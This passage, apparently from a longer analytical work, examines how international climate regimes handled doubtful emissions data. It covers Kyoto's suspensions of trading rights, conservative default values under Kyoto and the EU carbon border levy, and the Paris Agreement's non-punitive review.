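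The objection is that Romano was helping to judge a challenge to his own work. The branch asked the experts to explain the report and to assess Slovakia's new evidence against it. Someone in that position might defend the original findings too firmly, or give way too easily to end the dispute. The published decisions present the two experts' advice jointly, so outsiders cannot tell whether Romano would have reached the same conclusions alone.

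The branch dropped even this safeguard when it closed the case. In UNFCCC's *Decision on expert advice* (2013), it sought advice only from lead reviewers of the two teams that had examined Slovakia, and all three experts at the July 2013 meeting came from those teams. Slovakia had no reason to complain because the experts supported a result it wanted, but other states might have wanted an outsider's view on whether the unfinished measures mattered.

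A tribunal could keep most of the benefit if it heard the reviewer as a witness, let the state question them, and took advice on the merits only from outside experts. This would require more experts, and the secretariat already had trouble finding enough for the reviews.

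## When doubtful data cost a state its trading rights

Slovakia kept its trading rights throughout its dispute, but six other states lost theirs between 2008 and 2012 because of how they accounted for emissions, not because they emitted too much. In five cases the enforcement branch doubted the institutions that produced the state's figures. In the sixth, Croatia had added 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions without a valid legal basis.

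### From a review report to a ruling

Questions of implementation usually came from review teams, but under UNFCCC decision 27/CMP.1 a state could also raise one about itself or, with supporting evidence, about another state. The enforcement branch first checked that the question had enough evidence, was not trivial and concerned a requirement. The state could then reply in writing and ask for a hearing. After a preliminary finding, it could comment once more before the final decision.

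Under the ordinary procedure, a state had ten weeks to reply in writing. Under the expedited procedure, the Greek case took about 15 weeks from the branch's receipt of the question to the final decision, and the Croatian case took 13.

The branch had ten members, all with legal experience, who served in a personal capacity. If they could not agree, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from Annex I Parties and a majority of the others, so neither group could suspend a state alone.

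The branch could not impose fines, as UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* explains. A state that broke the reporting rules had to submit a plan to fix the problem, as Slovakia did. If it also failed to meet a condition for trading, the branch suspended its access to the carbon market. Separately, a state that missed its emission target would lose 1.3 tonnes of allowances in the next commitment period for every tonne over the limit.

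To trade under UNFCCC decision 9/CMP.1, a state needed, among other things, a correctly calculated assigned amount, a working national system, an annual inventory that met the rules, and a registry, which is an electronic system of accounts for emission units. States that met the conditions could trade until the branch suspended them, so an open question in a review report did not stop trade. Romania submitted its inventory in April 2010, but the review report was not final until May 2011, according to UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* (2012). The branch suspended Romania in August 2011, so doubts about the inventory did not affect its right to trade for the first sixteen months after submission.

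### The numerical tests

Decision 15/CMP.1 turned the inventory condition into five tests. A state failed if:

- its inventory was more than six weeks late;
- it left out a source that had made up at least 7 per cent of its emissions when a reviewed inventory last included it;
- adjustments raised its total for any one year of the commitment period by more than 7 per cent;
- the yearly percentages added up to more than 20 at any point in the period;
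- review teams adjusted the same key category, with at least 2 per cent of national emissions, three years in a row.

The last test had an exception for states that had asked the facilitative branch for help before the period began and were receiving it.

Suppose a state declares 100 million tonnes every year and review teams adjust its totals as follows:

| Year | Total adjustment (million tonnes) | Increase | Running sum |
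|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 6 | 6% | 6 |
| 2009 | 5 | 5% | 11 |
| 2010 | 4 | 4% | 15 |
| 2011 | 6 | 6% | 21 |

No single year's adjustment exceeds 7 per cent, but the running sum goes above 20 in the fourth year, so the state fails. If the adjustment were 4 per cent in all five years, the sum would be exactly 20 and the state would pass.

The test for repeated adjustments ignores their size. If cattle account for 3 million tonnes and review teams add 200,000 tonnes to that figure three years in a row, the running sum is only 0.6, but the state still fails the test. Without this test, a government could have accepted a small loss of allowances every year and never fixed its data.

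The percentages include the conservativeness factor, which can make the tests harsher than they look. Suppose a state does not document its estimate for a category that makes up 20 per cent of national emissions and is in the highest band of uncertainty, so the team has to replace the whole estimate. Even if the team's best estimate equals the state's own, the factor of 1.37 raises the national total by 7.4 per cent. The state then loses its eligibility without any evidence that it underestimated its emissions. Few states had such a large and uncertain category, though some with a lot of farming may have come close.

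Most adjustments were far below these limits. Slovakia's disputed ones came to about 0.8 per cent a year. The branch based the suspensions described here mostly on the requirement to have a working national system, and none of them on a numerical test. That requirement has no numerical threshold and leaves much more to judgement.

### Greece

In the first half of 2007, the Greek environment ministry took over the technical work on the inventory from an outside contractor. International reviewers examined the system during the change. According to the decisions reprinted in the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008), the reviewers could not establish who was now responsible for what, had no information on how the old team was passing on its knowledge, and could not meet the people taking over. The inventory due in April 2007 arrived in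 late November. By early 2008 the ministry had given part of the work to a new contractor, which raised the same doubts.

At a hearing in March 2008, Greece explained its new arrangements. The branch acknowledged the progress but still doubted the staff's competence and the system's ability to cope with staff turnover. On 17 April it suspended Greece's trading rights by eight votes to one. Greece had submitted its next inventory on time, but the branch held that this alone did not prove the system worked. It wanted reviewers to visit again and examine an inventory that the new system had produced. This was sensible, because a government can easily describe a good system on paper.

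Greece sent a plan in July, but the branch found that it contained too little information to be assessed. On 27 October, Greece submitted a revised plan and asked for its trading rights back. The branch restored them on 13 November, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2009).

The branch suspended Greece because it could not be confident in the country's future emission figures, although it had not found any existing figure to be wrong. This was hard on a state in the middle of a reorganisation. But if the branch had waited for proof of bad figures, Greece could already have sold allowances based on them.

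### Croatia

Croatia became independent in 1991. In 1990, its base year, it used a lot of electricity from power stations elsewhere in Yugoslavia, so the emissions from generating it were not in Croatia's own inventory. In 2006 the members of the climate convention allowed Croatia to add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions, which were then about 31.7 million tonnes. Croatia used the higher figure to calculate its assigned amount under the Kyoto Protocol.

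Croatia's target was 95 per cent of base-year emissions, so adding 3.5 million tonnes to the base year increased its claim by 3.5 × 0.95 × 5 = 16.6 million tonnes over the five-year commitment period. The reviewers calculated an assigned amount of 148.8 million tonnes without the addition, so Croatia was claiming about 11 per cent more than they had calculated.

The dispute was about whether a decision by the convention's members also applied under the protocol. In the UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010), Croatia argued that the protocol grew out of the convention and had to be read with it. It also complained of unequal treatment, saying that six other countries had relied on decisions under the convention without needing a second decision under the protocol. Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had used base years other than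 1990, and Iceland had a special rule for large industrial projects.

The branch replied in its final decision of November 2009, published by the UNFCCC, that the protocol let formerly communist states choose a different base year but did not let them add tonnes to one. It also said that whether review teams treated states equally was outside its mandate. The branch's reading fits the text better, since the 2006 decision mentioned only commitments under the convention, but Croatia had the stronger argument on fairness, because choosing another base year would not have solved its problem. The branch suggested that Croatia raise its circumstances with the protocol's members, who could have changed the rule.

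Croatia appealed to those members in January 2010, alleging a denial of due process and a conflict of interest. UNFCCC's *Background information on the evidence from a Party* (2010) describes the alleged conflict. An alternate member of the branch had belonged to the European Union's delegation in 2006, when the EU expressed a reservation about applying the decision to the Kyoto Protocol. He had helped to prepare the preliminary finding but was not among the members who adopted it. The objection still had some merit, because members who serve in a personal capacity may have represented a government on the same issue.

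At least three-quarters of the states voting would have had to support overturning the decision, and the suspension remained in force during the appeal. The members did not finish considering the appeal at their session in late 2010, and Croatia withdrew it in August 2011. The withdrawal letter, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011), contains no explanation. Croatia had just finished negotiating to join the EU, which may have played a part. In December it accepted the reviewers' figures, and the branch restored its rights on 8 February 2012, as UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012) records.

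### The other cases

| State | Main issue | Branch's decision | Rights restored | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | National system during staff changes | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 7 months |
| Canada | No registry | 15 June 2008 (closed) | Not applicable | None |
| Croatia | Addition to the base year | 26 November 2009 | 8 February 2012 | 26 months |
| Bulgaria | National system | 28 June 2010 | 4 February 2011 | 7 months |
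| Romania | National system, including land use | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 10½ months |
| Ukraine | National system, including land use | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | National system, including land use | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 | 10 months |

Bulgaria's institutions and technical expertise appeared insufficient, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Bulgaria under the Kyoto Protocol*. The enforcement branch restored Bulgaria's trading rights after a revised plan and a new review report. Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania also submitted plans and updated reports before they could trade again.

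All three states had trouble reporting on land use. Ukraine, for example, could not classify its land consistently or account for all changes in stored carbon, according to the Climate Litigation Database. In the first commitment period, the quality of land-use estimates did not count towards the inventory condition. But the national system had to cover removals by forests as well as emissions, so a state could still lose its trading rights over poor land-use reporting.

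Canada narrowly avoided suspension. It had no registry when the reviewers visited, and it blamed the delay on procurement rules, although it had begun procurement only in July 2007. An independent technical assessment approved the new registry two days before the hearing in June 2008, and the branch closed the case. Its decision still recorded that Canada had been in breach when the review report came out. Canada objected that the branch could judge only a state's current compliance, and asked it to delete the passage. The branch treated the case as closed and did not change its decision. If past breaches could not be recorded, a state would have little reason to fix a problem before the hearing.

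UNFCCC lists several later cases before the branch, including those of Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein and a second one against Ukraine.

### Disputes about data and disputes about law

Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania could end their suspensions by making changes that a review team could check on a second visit. They might need more staff, clearer contracts or better land records. Canada's case was similar, since technicians could test whether its registry worked.

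Both sides in Croatia's case knew where the 3.5 million tonnes came from and disagreed only about whether they counted, so better data could not have solved the problem. The branch invited three experts, all from the team that had reviewed Croatia, and only one gave advice at the meeting. Inventory specialists are not especially qualified to say how one treaty affects another. Croatia's suspension lasted more than twice as long as any of the others and ended when the country gave up its claim. Kyoto's members could have avoided much of this by deciding the legal question before the review began.

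Even in the disputes about data, the enforcement branch depended on review teams to apply the same standard everywhere. One team might refer a poorly documented national system to the committee, while another might only recommend improvements. The full Compliance Committee expressed concern about consistency in its 2008 report, and in 2009 it noted that two of the states before the branch had raised the issue. Five of the six suspended states were formerly communist, but it is unclear from the decisions alone whether their administrations were weaker or reviewers were stricter with them.

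### Did the money matter?

Trading rights were valuable to some of these states. *More Ukraine Carbon Trade* (The Moscow Times, 2012) reports that Ukraine had sold more than 100 million tonnes of allowances since 2009, more than any other developed country. At an assumed price of 5 euros a tonne, those sales would be worth more than 500 million euros, far more than it costs to run an inventory office. Ukraine's suspension was also the shortest. While a government was suspended, its private companies could not trade credits from joint projects among industrialised states either.

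Luxembourg is a rough comparison. It owed the secretariat a national communication, a periodic report on climate policy, but submitting this report late did not affect trading rights. By October 2009 the report was nearly four years overdue, and the committee could only express concern and ask the protocol's members what it was allowed to do. Greece, which did face suspension, repaired its system within seven months.

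The evidence is still limited. Romania and Lithuania also had surplus allowances, but their suspensions lasted about twice as long as Ukraine's. The length of a suspension probably depended on when a new review could take place as well as on how hard the government worked. Publicity may have mattered too, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the money.

A suspended state could still issue credits from joint projects if it had a valid assigned amount and a registry, and if an independent body verified the credits under international supervision. States with a faulty national system, such as Ukraine, could use this route, but Croatia could not because its assigned amount was in dispute. Croatia nevertheless held out the longest, perhaps because it hoped to gain 16.6 million tonnes of allowances.

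Academics disagreed about the compliance system. Sebastian Oberthür and René Lefeber gave a largely favourable account of its early years in *Holding Countries to Account* (2010). They knew the system well but were hardly neutral, because Oberthür had chaired the enforcement branch and Lefeber had cast the only vote against suspending Greece. The economist Scott Barrett was sceptical before the first case began. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argued that a state that missed its target could keep postponing the penalty, demand a looser limit for the next period to offset it, or leave the treaty.

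### Canada leaves

Canada's target was to cut emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2011 they were well above the 1990 level. In December of that year the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw from the protocol and said that meeting the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Members could leave with a year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the commitment period and long before the enforcement branch could have ruled on the target.

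If Canada had stayed, the penalty might still have been ineffective. The branch would have deducted the excess, plus a 30 per cent surcharge, from Canada's allowances for the next period, but Canada had already refused to accept a limit for that period. Suspending its right to sell allowances would not have hurt much either, since Canada had none to spare.

Canada's withdrawal supports Barrett's view of how Kyoto enforced its emission limits, but it is weaker evidence against the sanctions for poor data. Canada had fixed its registry in 2008, when the repair was cheap, and its published inventories showed how far it was above its target. A suspended state could usually regain its trading rights by paying for more staff and better records. Canada would have had to spend billions to meet its emission limit, and it could leave the treaty without penalty.

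## Conservative defaults as a penalty for poor reporting

An adjustment was a less drastic response to poor data than suspending a state's trading rights. Decision 20/CMP.1 of the UNFCCC calls adjustment an incentive to report properly, and tells states not to delay a correction just because they can replace an adjustment later.

Suppose the reviewers' best estimate for an undocumented category is 100 and the conservativeness factor raises it to about 120. A state whose true figure is 100 can lower its assigned figure by about 20 by documenting the category, but a state whose true figure is 140 can keep its assigned figure about 20 too low by not documenting it. The rule that an adjustment could never lower a state's own figure does not prevent this, because the second state is unlikely to have reported 140.

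### Why silence can unravel

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently found conditions under which sellers do not benefit from withholding information about quality. In their models, sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it. Buyers assume that a seller without proof has something to hide, so the best sellers provide proof. This lowers the average quality of the rest, so the next best provide proof too, and the process continues until only the worst seller has no reason to do so.

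The same process works for emissions if the authority sets the default at the average of those who stay silent. Take five declarers with true figures of 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160:

| Default | Who now documents | Average of those still silent |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 and 100 | 140 |
| 140 | 120 | 150 |
| 150 | 140 | 160 |

At the end the authority knows all five figures, including that of the one silent declarer.

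The result depends on strong assumptions. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* mentions two, that disclosure costs nothing and that antifraud laws are strong enough to keep sellers truthful. The seller must also have the information, and buyers must know this. A government with poor statistics may not know its own emissions, so reviewers can infer little from its silence.

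Kyoto's defaults also did not change depending on who left their figures undocumented. If the default in the example remains at 120, only the first two declarers document their figures, and the accounts show 80 + 100 + 3 × 120 = 540, although true emissions are 600. Kyoto's last-resort method, the average of similar countries, had a related weakness because it relied on the better-documented ones. In the example, those average 90, and even the highest conservativeness factor, 1.37, raises that only to 123.

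If documenting a figure also burdens each declarer by the equivalent of 15 units, the process in the table stops one step early. With the default at 150, the declarer at 140 stays silent, because its figure plus the burden of documenting it comes to 155. The total is still right, because two declarers at 150 add up to the same as one at 140 and one at 160. A default set at the silent group's average can therefore keep the total accurate even when disclosure is incomplete, though it overstates one declarer's figure and understates the other's.

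The authority's starting point also matters. If it had begun at 160, the declarer at 140 would have documented its figure, since 155 is less than 160. Economists disagree about how much disclosure to expect when proof is costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that, when costs vary at random, full disclosure fails a standard test of credibility whenever an equilibrium with partial disclosure exists. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that small verification costs can still lead to full disclosure if investors read the information imperfectly. But in that model, the market price of non-disclosing firms falls as the better ones start to disclose, and a published table has no similar mechanism.

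*Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Cicala, Hémous and Olsen, 2022) proposes a tax with a moving default. A firm could pay tax on its own disclosed emissions or on the average emissions of the firms that disclose nothing. *Comments on : Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Henriet, 2023) explains that each clean firm that certifies its emissions raises the charge on those that don't. Cicala and colleagues calculated significant gains for methane from oil and gas fields. Their tax remains a proposal, and the largest default scheme now in operation uses fixed tables.

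### The EU's carbon border levy

Since January 2026 the European Union has charged importers of steel, aluminium, cement and some other goods for the emissions from making them. The levy is called the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, and its "adjustment" is unrelated to adjustments under the Kyoto Protocol. An importer can either declare a plant's actual emissions, which an accredited verifier must have checked, or use a default value for the product and its country of origin.

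For most goods the EU adds a mark-up to the default. OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* lists 10 per cent for 2026, 20 per cent for 2027 and 30 per cent from 2028. Fertilisers have a lower mark-up. For hot-rolled flat steel from India, GreenSutra's *What is the CBAM mark-up on steel default values?*, an advisory web page, gives a default of 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of steel. The mark-ups raise this to 4.71 in 2026, 5.14 in 2027 and 5.56 from 2028. An Indian mill that emits 5 tonnes per tonne of steel would therefore pay less by using the default in 2026, but more from 2027. A mill that emits 6 tonnes could use the default indefinitely and pay too little each year.

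The European Commission explains why the default values must be conservative in the regulation's preamble, reproduced by the Norwegian database Europalov in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025). The levy would fail if importers could use defaults below their goods' actual emissions. The mark-up allows for plants that are dirtier than their country's average. The Commission could not easily check plant data from abroad, so it based the mark-up on how far EU plants differ from the EU average. This is a weak substitute if plants elsewhere vary more.

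Some defaults are already high before the mark-up. *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*, by the steel distributors' association EUROMETAL, describes how the Commission used data from the levy's trial phase. Where the Commission had more than 30 data points for a product and origin, it used the 90th percentile, provided that this exceeded the original default and the origin had more than 3 per cent of the import market. Kyoto's factors were meant to reach only the 75th percentile. A default at the 90th percentile gives most producers a reason to document their emissions, but it also penalises an average producer who cannot get a verifier.

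Verifiers were scarce in the first year. Shanghai Metals Market's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags* described a bottleneck for Asian stainless steel exporters in July 2026. Verifiers could access the levy's registry only from 1 September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance* (2026). The Commission had expected a shortage and gave it as one reason for starting with a low mark-up.

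Even with enough verifiers, proof would not pay for everyone. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, a report for the climate think tank Sandbag, estimates that a Chinese exporter of flat steel may do better with defaults if it ships less than 550 tonnes a year to the EU. By 2034 the break-even point falls to 350 tonnes. The logic is that of a fixed cost:

break-even tonnage = cost of proof ÷ saving per tonne

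If proving emissions costs an exporter 22,000 euros and saves 40 euros a tonne, for instance, it saves money only above 550 tonnes. Exporters that ship less may use the default even if their steel is clean, so their use of it is not evidence of high emissions.

Manufacturers have also complained about defaults. On 1 December 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the levy to 417 more products from 2028 (Silva, 2026, *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*). Makers of cars, car parts, farm machinery and municipal equipment asked for a gradual start. They warned that a lack of verified data would force companies to use defaults that may overstate real emissions (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). They have an interest in a lower bill, but the warning is plausible for a machine with hundreds of parts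 from different suppliers.

We do not yet know whether the mark-up makes more companies document their emissions. Importers do not have to submit their first annual declarations until 2027, so the only evidence so far is complaints and forecasts.

The forecasts suggest that companies can reduce what they owe without cutting emissions. If Chinese exports have the country's average emissions, Neder estimates the yearly levy on them at 1,385 million euros once it applies in full in 2034. If China sends its lowest-carbon products to the EU, the estimate falls to 303 million euros. Producers could do this just by changing which customers receive the cleaner goods, and every declaration could still be accurate. The provisional deal gives the Commission more power to act against this practice, known as resource shuffling.

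### Filling gaps in a plant's record

Inside the EU, the emissions trading system sets defaults on a much smaller scale. Its Monitoring and Reporting Regulation of 2018 requires an operator with missing data to fill the gap with a conservative estimate. For a plant that measures gas concentrations continuously, the regulation gives a formula:

substitute value = average concentration + 2 × standard deviation

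Suppose a plant's monitor averages 200 milligrams per cubic metre with a standard deviation of 15, and it fails for ten days. The operator enters 230 for the missing hours. If the readings follow a bell curve, only about 2 per cent of them are higher than that. Because the gap is short, the substitution raises the year's total by only 0.4 per cent if the gas flow is steady. This gives the operator a reason to repair the monitor without heavily penalising an honest breakdown.

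This default comes from the plant's own record, so a clean plant is not penalised for the higher emissions of other plants. But the default can be too low. If an accident causes the monitor to fail and the concentration during the gap is actually 600, entering 230 understates the year's emissions by almost 5 per cent. The regulation therefore requires the operator to use the average from a period with similar conditions if special circumstances applied during the gap. After an unusual accident, the operator may have no such period, and someone still has to notice that the circumstances were special.

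In the trading system, if an operator submits no verified annual report, the national authority conservatively estimates its emissions. The operator must then surrender allowances for that amount.

### Looking for self-serving reports

Conservative defaults may mostly penalize evasion or mostly penalize limited capacity, depending on why declarers fail to document their figures. Alexander Zahar, an environmental lawyer, looked for signs of evasion under the Kyoto Protocol in *Does self-interest skew state reporting of greenhouse gas emissions?* (2010) by examining how the first reviews changed states' base-year inventories. Overestimating base-year emissions brought a state extra allowances, so if states had generally exaggerated, the reviews should have lowered their figures. He concluded that the information raised many questions but provided "few concrete answers".

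Better data might not have settled the matter. Reviewers were mandated to guard against overestimates in the base year, so they had reason to press hardest on figures that looked too high. Suppose five of ten honest states were 2 per cent too high by accident and the other five were 2 per cent too low. If reviewers challenged only the first five, every correction would be downward, and the states would look dishonest as a group. A lack of downward corrections would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that states were honest or that reviewers missed the exaggeration. Pulles's later finding that recalculations of 2008 emissions went up about as often as down has the same limitation.

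To separate intent from error, a researcher would need to know what officials knew when they chose a method. A researcher could also compare states near their limits with states that had many spare allowances, since only the first group had much to gain. That comparison would probably be weak, because there are fewer than 40 states and their economies differ greatly.

### Weak administrations and safe hiding places

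Slovakia's case supports the objection that conservative defaults penalize poor administration as well as evasion. The country had more emission allowances than it needed, so it had little reason to hide transport emissions, but its officials could not explain their model in time. An authority that treats this kind of failure as evidence of evasion will often be wrong.

Errors in the defaults can make this worse. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026) records that the Commission corrected the border levy's tables in July 2026. Transcription errors had left out values for certain goods from Zambia, Zimbabwe, Liberia and four other places, so importers had to use the general value for unlisted countries, which was at least as high as the missing one. The Commission made the correction retroactive, but small exporters may already have lost customers because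 of the higher charge.

One reply is to help weak declarers before charging them. The European Commission has published ten guidance documents for plants outside the EU and promises translations into eleven more languages (*CBAM legislation and guidance*). But a poor exporter may also need money for meters and verifiers. A more basic defence of the default is that other participants need protection from an understated figure, whatever its cause. This defence is strongest when the declarer could have afforded to keep records. For example, it would be reasonable to expect better records from a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run than from a small steel exporter.

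The opposite objection is that a mild default lets declarers hide high figures. The risk grows when they can choose between actual and default values for each part. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, the border levy lets a producer combine the two for its precursors, the materials that go into a product. Suppose a product has two precursors, each with a default of 2.2 including the mark-up, and true figures of 1.5 and 2.8. If the producer documents the first and uses the default for the second, it declares 3.7, although the true total is 4.3. A producer might also claim not to know where a precursor came from, to avoid the high default of a high-emitting country. The Commission prevents this by requiring such a producer to use the value for the country with the highest emissions.

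Defaults that rise over time partly answer both objections. Honest declarers get a year or two to build up their records, and then fewer declarers can gain by staying silent as the default rises. But the border levy's mark-up stops rising in 2028, and after that a plant with emissions far above its country's average can still hide them by accepting the default. Starting low can also leave more declarers silent. In the example with five declarers, a default that began at 120 and followed the silent group stopped at 150 and left two declarers silent, while a default that began at 160 left only one silent.

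Audits can catch the worst declarers, whose emissions exceed any reasonable default. A declarer that emits 140 but withholds its data and is assigned a default of 120 has its emissions undercounted by 20. If the authority audits one declarer in ten and only counts the true emissions of those it catches, withholding data still gains a declarer 18 on average. The authority would have to add a penalty of more than 180 to outweigh that gain, or just over 20 if it audited half of the declarers.

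Such a penalty is hard to justify when the law lets declarers choose the default freely, as the border levy does. Kyoto was stricter, because a state could lose its trading rights after repeated adjustments to the same key category. An authority without that power could still audit a random sample of the declarers who use the default and set the next default at the average it finds. This would approximate the moving default that Cicala and colleagues recommend, without requiring proof that anyone meant to deceive.

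## The Paris Agreement's review without adjustments

A conservative default works only if somebody has the power to enter it in the accounts, and nobody has that power under the Paris Agreement of 2015. States choose their own climate targets, called nationally determined contributions, and renew them every five years. Article 13 requires every Party, including China and India, to report its emissions and its progress toward its target. Experts review the reports, but a figure they consider wrong stays in the inventory until the state changes it.

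The detailed rules are in decision 18/CMA.1, UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). Each Party submits a biennial transparency report, which contains the data needed to track its target and an inventory based on the 2006 IPCC guidelines. The first reports were due by 31 December 2024. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for the second. The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose.

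### What reviewers may and may not do

Much of the Paris review resembles the Kyoto one, except that the team never calculates a replacement figure. The team sends questions at least four weeks before the review week, and the state should answer within two weeks. At the end of the review week, the team hands over draft "areas of improvement" instead of the list of unresolved problems a Kyoto team would have handed over. These are recommendations where the rules say a state "shall" do something and encouragements where the wording is weaker. The draft report follows within two months, the state has a month to comment, and the team finishes the report a month later.

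The decision requires reviewers to work in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner" that respects national sovereignty and avoids undue burden. It also forbids them to:

- make political judgements;
- review whether a state's target is adequate or appropriate, or whether it chose suitable indicators of progress;
- review whether its domestic actions are adequate;
- review whether it gives enough support to other countries;
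- question a developing country's decision to use the special flexibility described below, its timetable for improvement, or its capacity to do without the flexibility.

This list does not include replacing a number. Kyoto's reviewers could adjust estimates because Article 5 of the protocol provided for it, and the Paris Agreement has no equivalent article. In the earlier example of the nitric acid plant with an undocumented emission factor, a Kyoto team would have raised the figure from 1,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide to 1,452. A Paris team would recommend that the state document the factor, but the inventory would still show 1,000 tonnes.

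Even the recommendations can be mild. In September 2025 the lead reviewers agreed on how to treat a state that uses the simplest method, tier 1, for a key category. Their guidance is in UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025):

| What the state has done | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| Explained in its inventory that it lacks the resources for a higher tier | Encourage it to try |
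| Given evidence of this only during the review | Recommend adding the explanation, and encourage it to try |
| Given no such explanation | Recommend a suitable method or a documented reason for not using one |

In the last case, the state can satisfy the recommendation by writing a paragraph, without changing the estimate.

The burden of proof has also shifted from the state to the reviewers in some parts of the review. Under Kyoto, reviewers had to assume that an estimate broke the rules if the state did not provide the data behind it. Under the Paris Agreement, a state's report must focus on the climate policies with the largest effect on emissions. If the state declares that its list of policies does this, reviewers should accept the declaration unless they have clear evidence against it. This rule covers the description of policies, not the inventory.

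### Flexibility for developing countries

A developing country can use looser rules for some parts of its report if it decides that it needs them. WRI's *Technical Details*, a guide by an environmental research organisation, lists every such provision. These are the main ones for inventories:

| Subject | Standard rule | With flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Key categories | Those that make up 95% of emissions or of the trend | At least 85% |
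| Uncertainty | Numerical estimates for all categories | A discussion in words for key categories, if data are lacking |
| Gases | Seven | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any others in the state's target, carbon trading or earlier reports |
| Latest year covered | Two years before submission | Three years before |
| Sources too small to estimate | Below 0.05% of national emissions each | Below 0.1% each |

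In the invented country with five categories, power stations and road transport account for 87.8 per cent of the trend. With the threshold at 85 per cent, refrigerant gases are therefore no longer a key category, and the compiler does not need a better method for them. If the country reports only three gases, the inventory leaves out refrigerant gases, although they have grown from nothing to 3 per cent of emissions.

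The state must name each flexibility provision it uses, explain what it lacks and estimate when it will improve. Reviewers can check that it has provided this information, but not whether the explanation is true. The lead reviewers also told teams not to ask for an improvement "in the next submission" when a state has used flexibility, so the state's own estimate is the only deadline.

These provisions address the complaint that Kyoto's defaults penalized countries with weak administrations, but they make it hard to tell whether a country really lacks staff or just finds it convenient to say so.

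### The Article 15 committee

Article 15 of the Paris Agreement set up a committee to promote compliance and requires it to be non-punitive. Under decision 20/CMA.1 of 2018 (not to be confused with 20/CMP.1, the Kyoto decision on adjustments), the committee opens a case when a state has not submitted a target or a mandatory report. It does not assess the quality of the contents. If a report has "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the rules, the committee can discuss them only with the state's consent. It can help the state look for money and advice, recommend an action plan, or issue a finding of fact, but it has no power to impose suspensions.

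The Paris Agreement's compliance committee has been busy with missing documents. By July 2026, 149 Parties had submitted their latest targets and 105 had met the mandatory reporting requirements, according to UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) counts 45 states without a new target, 12 of which had ignored the committee's repeated enquiries. The US think tank C2ES (2026) reports that 208 Parties breached procedural duties in 2025, but this must be a count of cases, because the agreement has fewer than 200 Parties. About 59 cases were still open in August 2026.

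The lead reviewers have asked for more contact with the committee, partly to define which inconsistencies count as significant and persistent. A bad estimate that a state never corrects could therefore reach the committee one day, if the state agrees, but the committee could not change the number.

### Why negotiators left adjustments out

The omission was almost certainly deliberate, because negotiators adopted both the Paris Agreement and revised rules for adjustments under the Kyoto Protocol at the same conference in December 2015. Neither the agreement nor decision 18/CMA.1 includes a reason, so any explanation has to combine the negotiating record with some inference.

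The best-supported explanation for the lack of adjustments is that states are not legally bound to achieve their targets. *Transparency of action and support in the Paris Agreement*, by Winkler, Mantlana and Letete, reports that negotiators blocked wording under which states "shall implement" or "shall achieve" their targets. Major players refused to commit to this but accepted a mandatory review. Two of the three researchers worked for South Africa's environment department, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The paper adds that "hard" accountability might have required enforcement like Kyoto's, and that the agreement has a "soft" version instead. It is a strong inference, rather than a documented fact, that negotiators saw no need to correct a number that could not put a state in breach.

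EU law supports this inference. EU member states still have binding annual limits on emissions from transport, buildings, farming and some other sources. The EU's 2018 governance regulation lets the European Commission calculate "technical corrections" to their inventories when it checks compliance. The same governments accept no such corrections under the Paris Agreement, which sets no binding limits on their emissions.

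A related explanation for the lack of adjustments is that Paris has no assigned amounts, and so no central account of allowances that requires a correct figure. Under Kyoto, emissions trading gave other states a direct interest in each correction. This explanation is entirely inferred, and it cannot be complete, because a corrected figure would still help other governments judge a state's progress and add up the world's emissions.

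The record partly supports the claim that large emitters refused intrusive review. Winkler and colleagues note that the reporting and checking of emissions was reportedly central to the talks between the United States and China, India, Brazil and South Africa that helped produce the Copenhagen Accord of 2009. The accord included a promise to respect national sovereignty when other countries examined developing countries' reports. The Cancún Agreements of 2010 added "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive", again for developing countries only, and the Paris Agreement extended this standard to all countries. The record therefore shows that large emitters argued about review and that the resulting texts protected them. But Winkler and colleagues do not name the major players who opposed a duty to achieve targets, and that dispute was not about adjustments. It remains an inference that any particular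 government would have rejected the agreement over adjustments. Large emitters were also not the only countries with concerns, since the poorest countries and small islands were especially worried about undue burdens.

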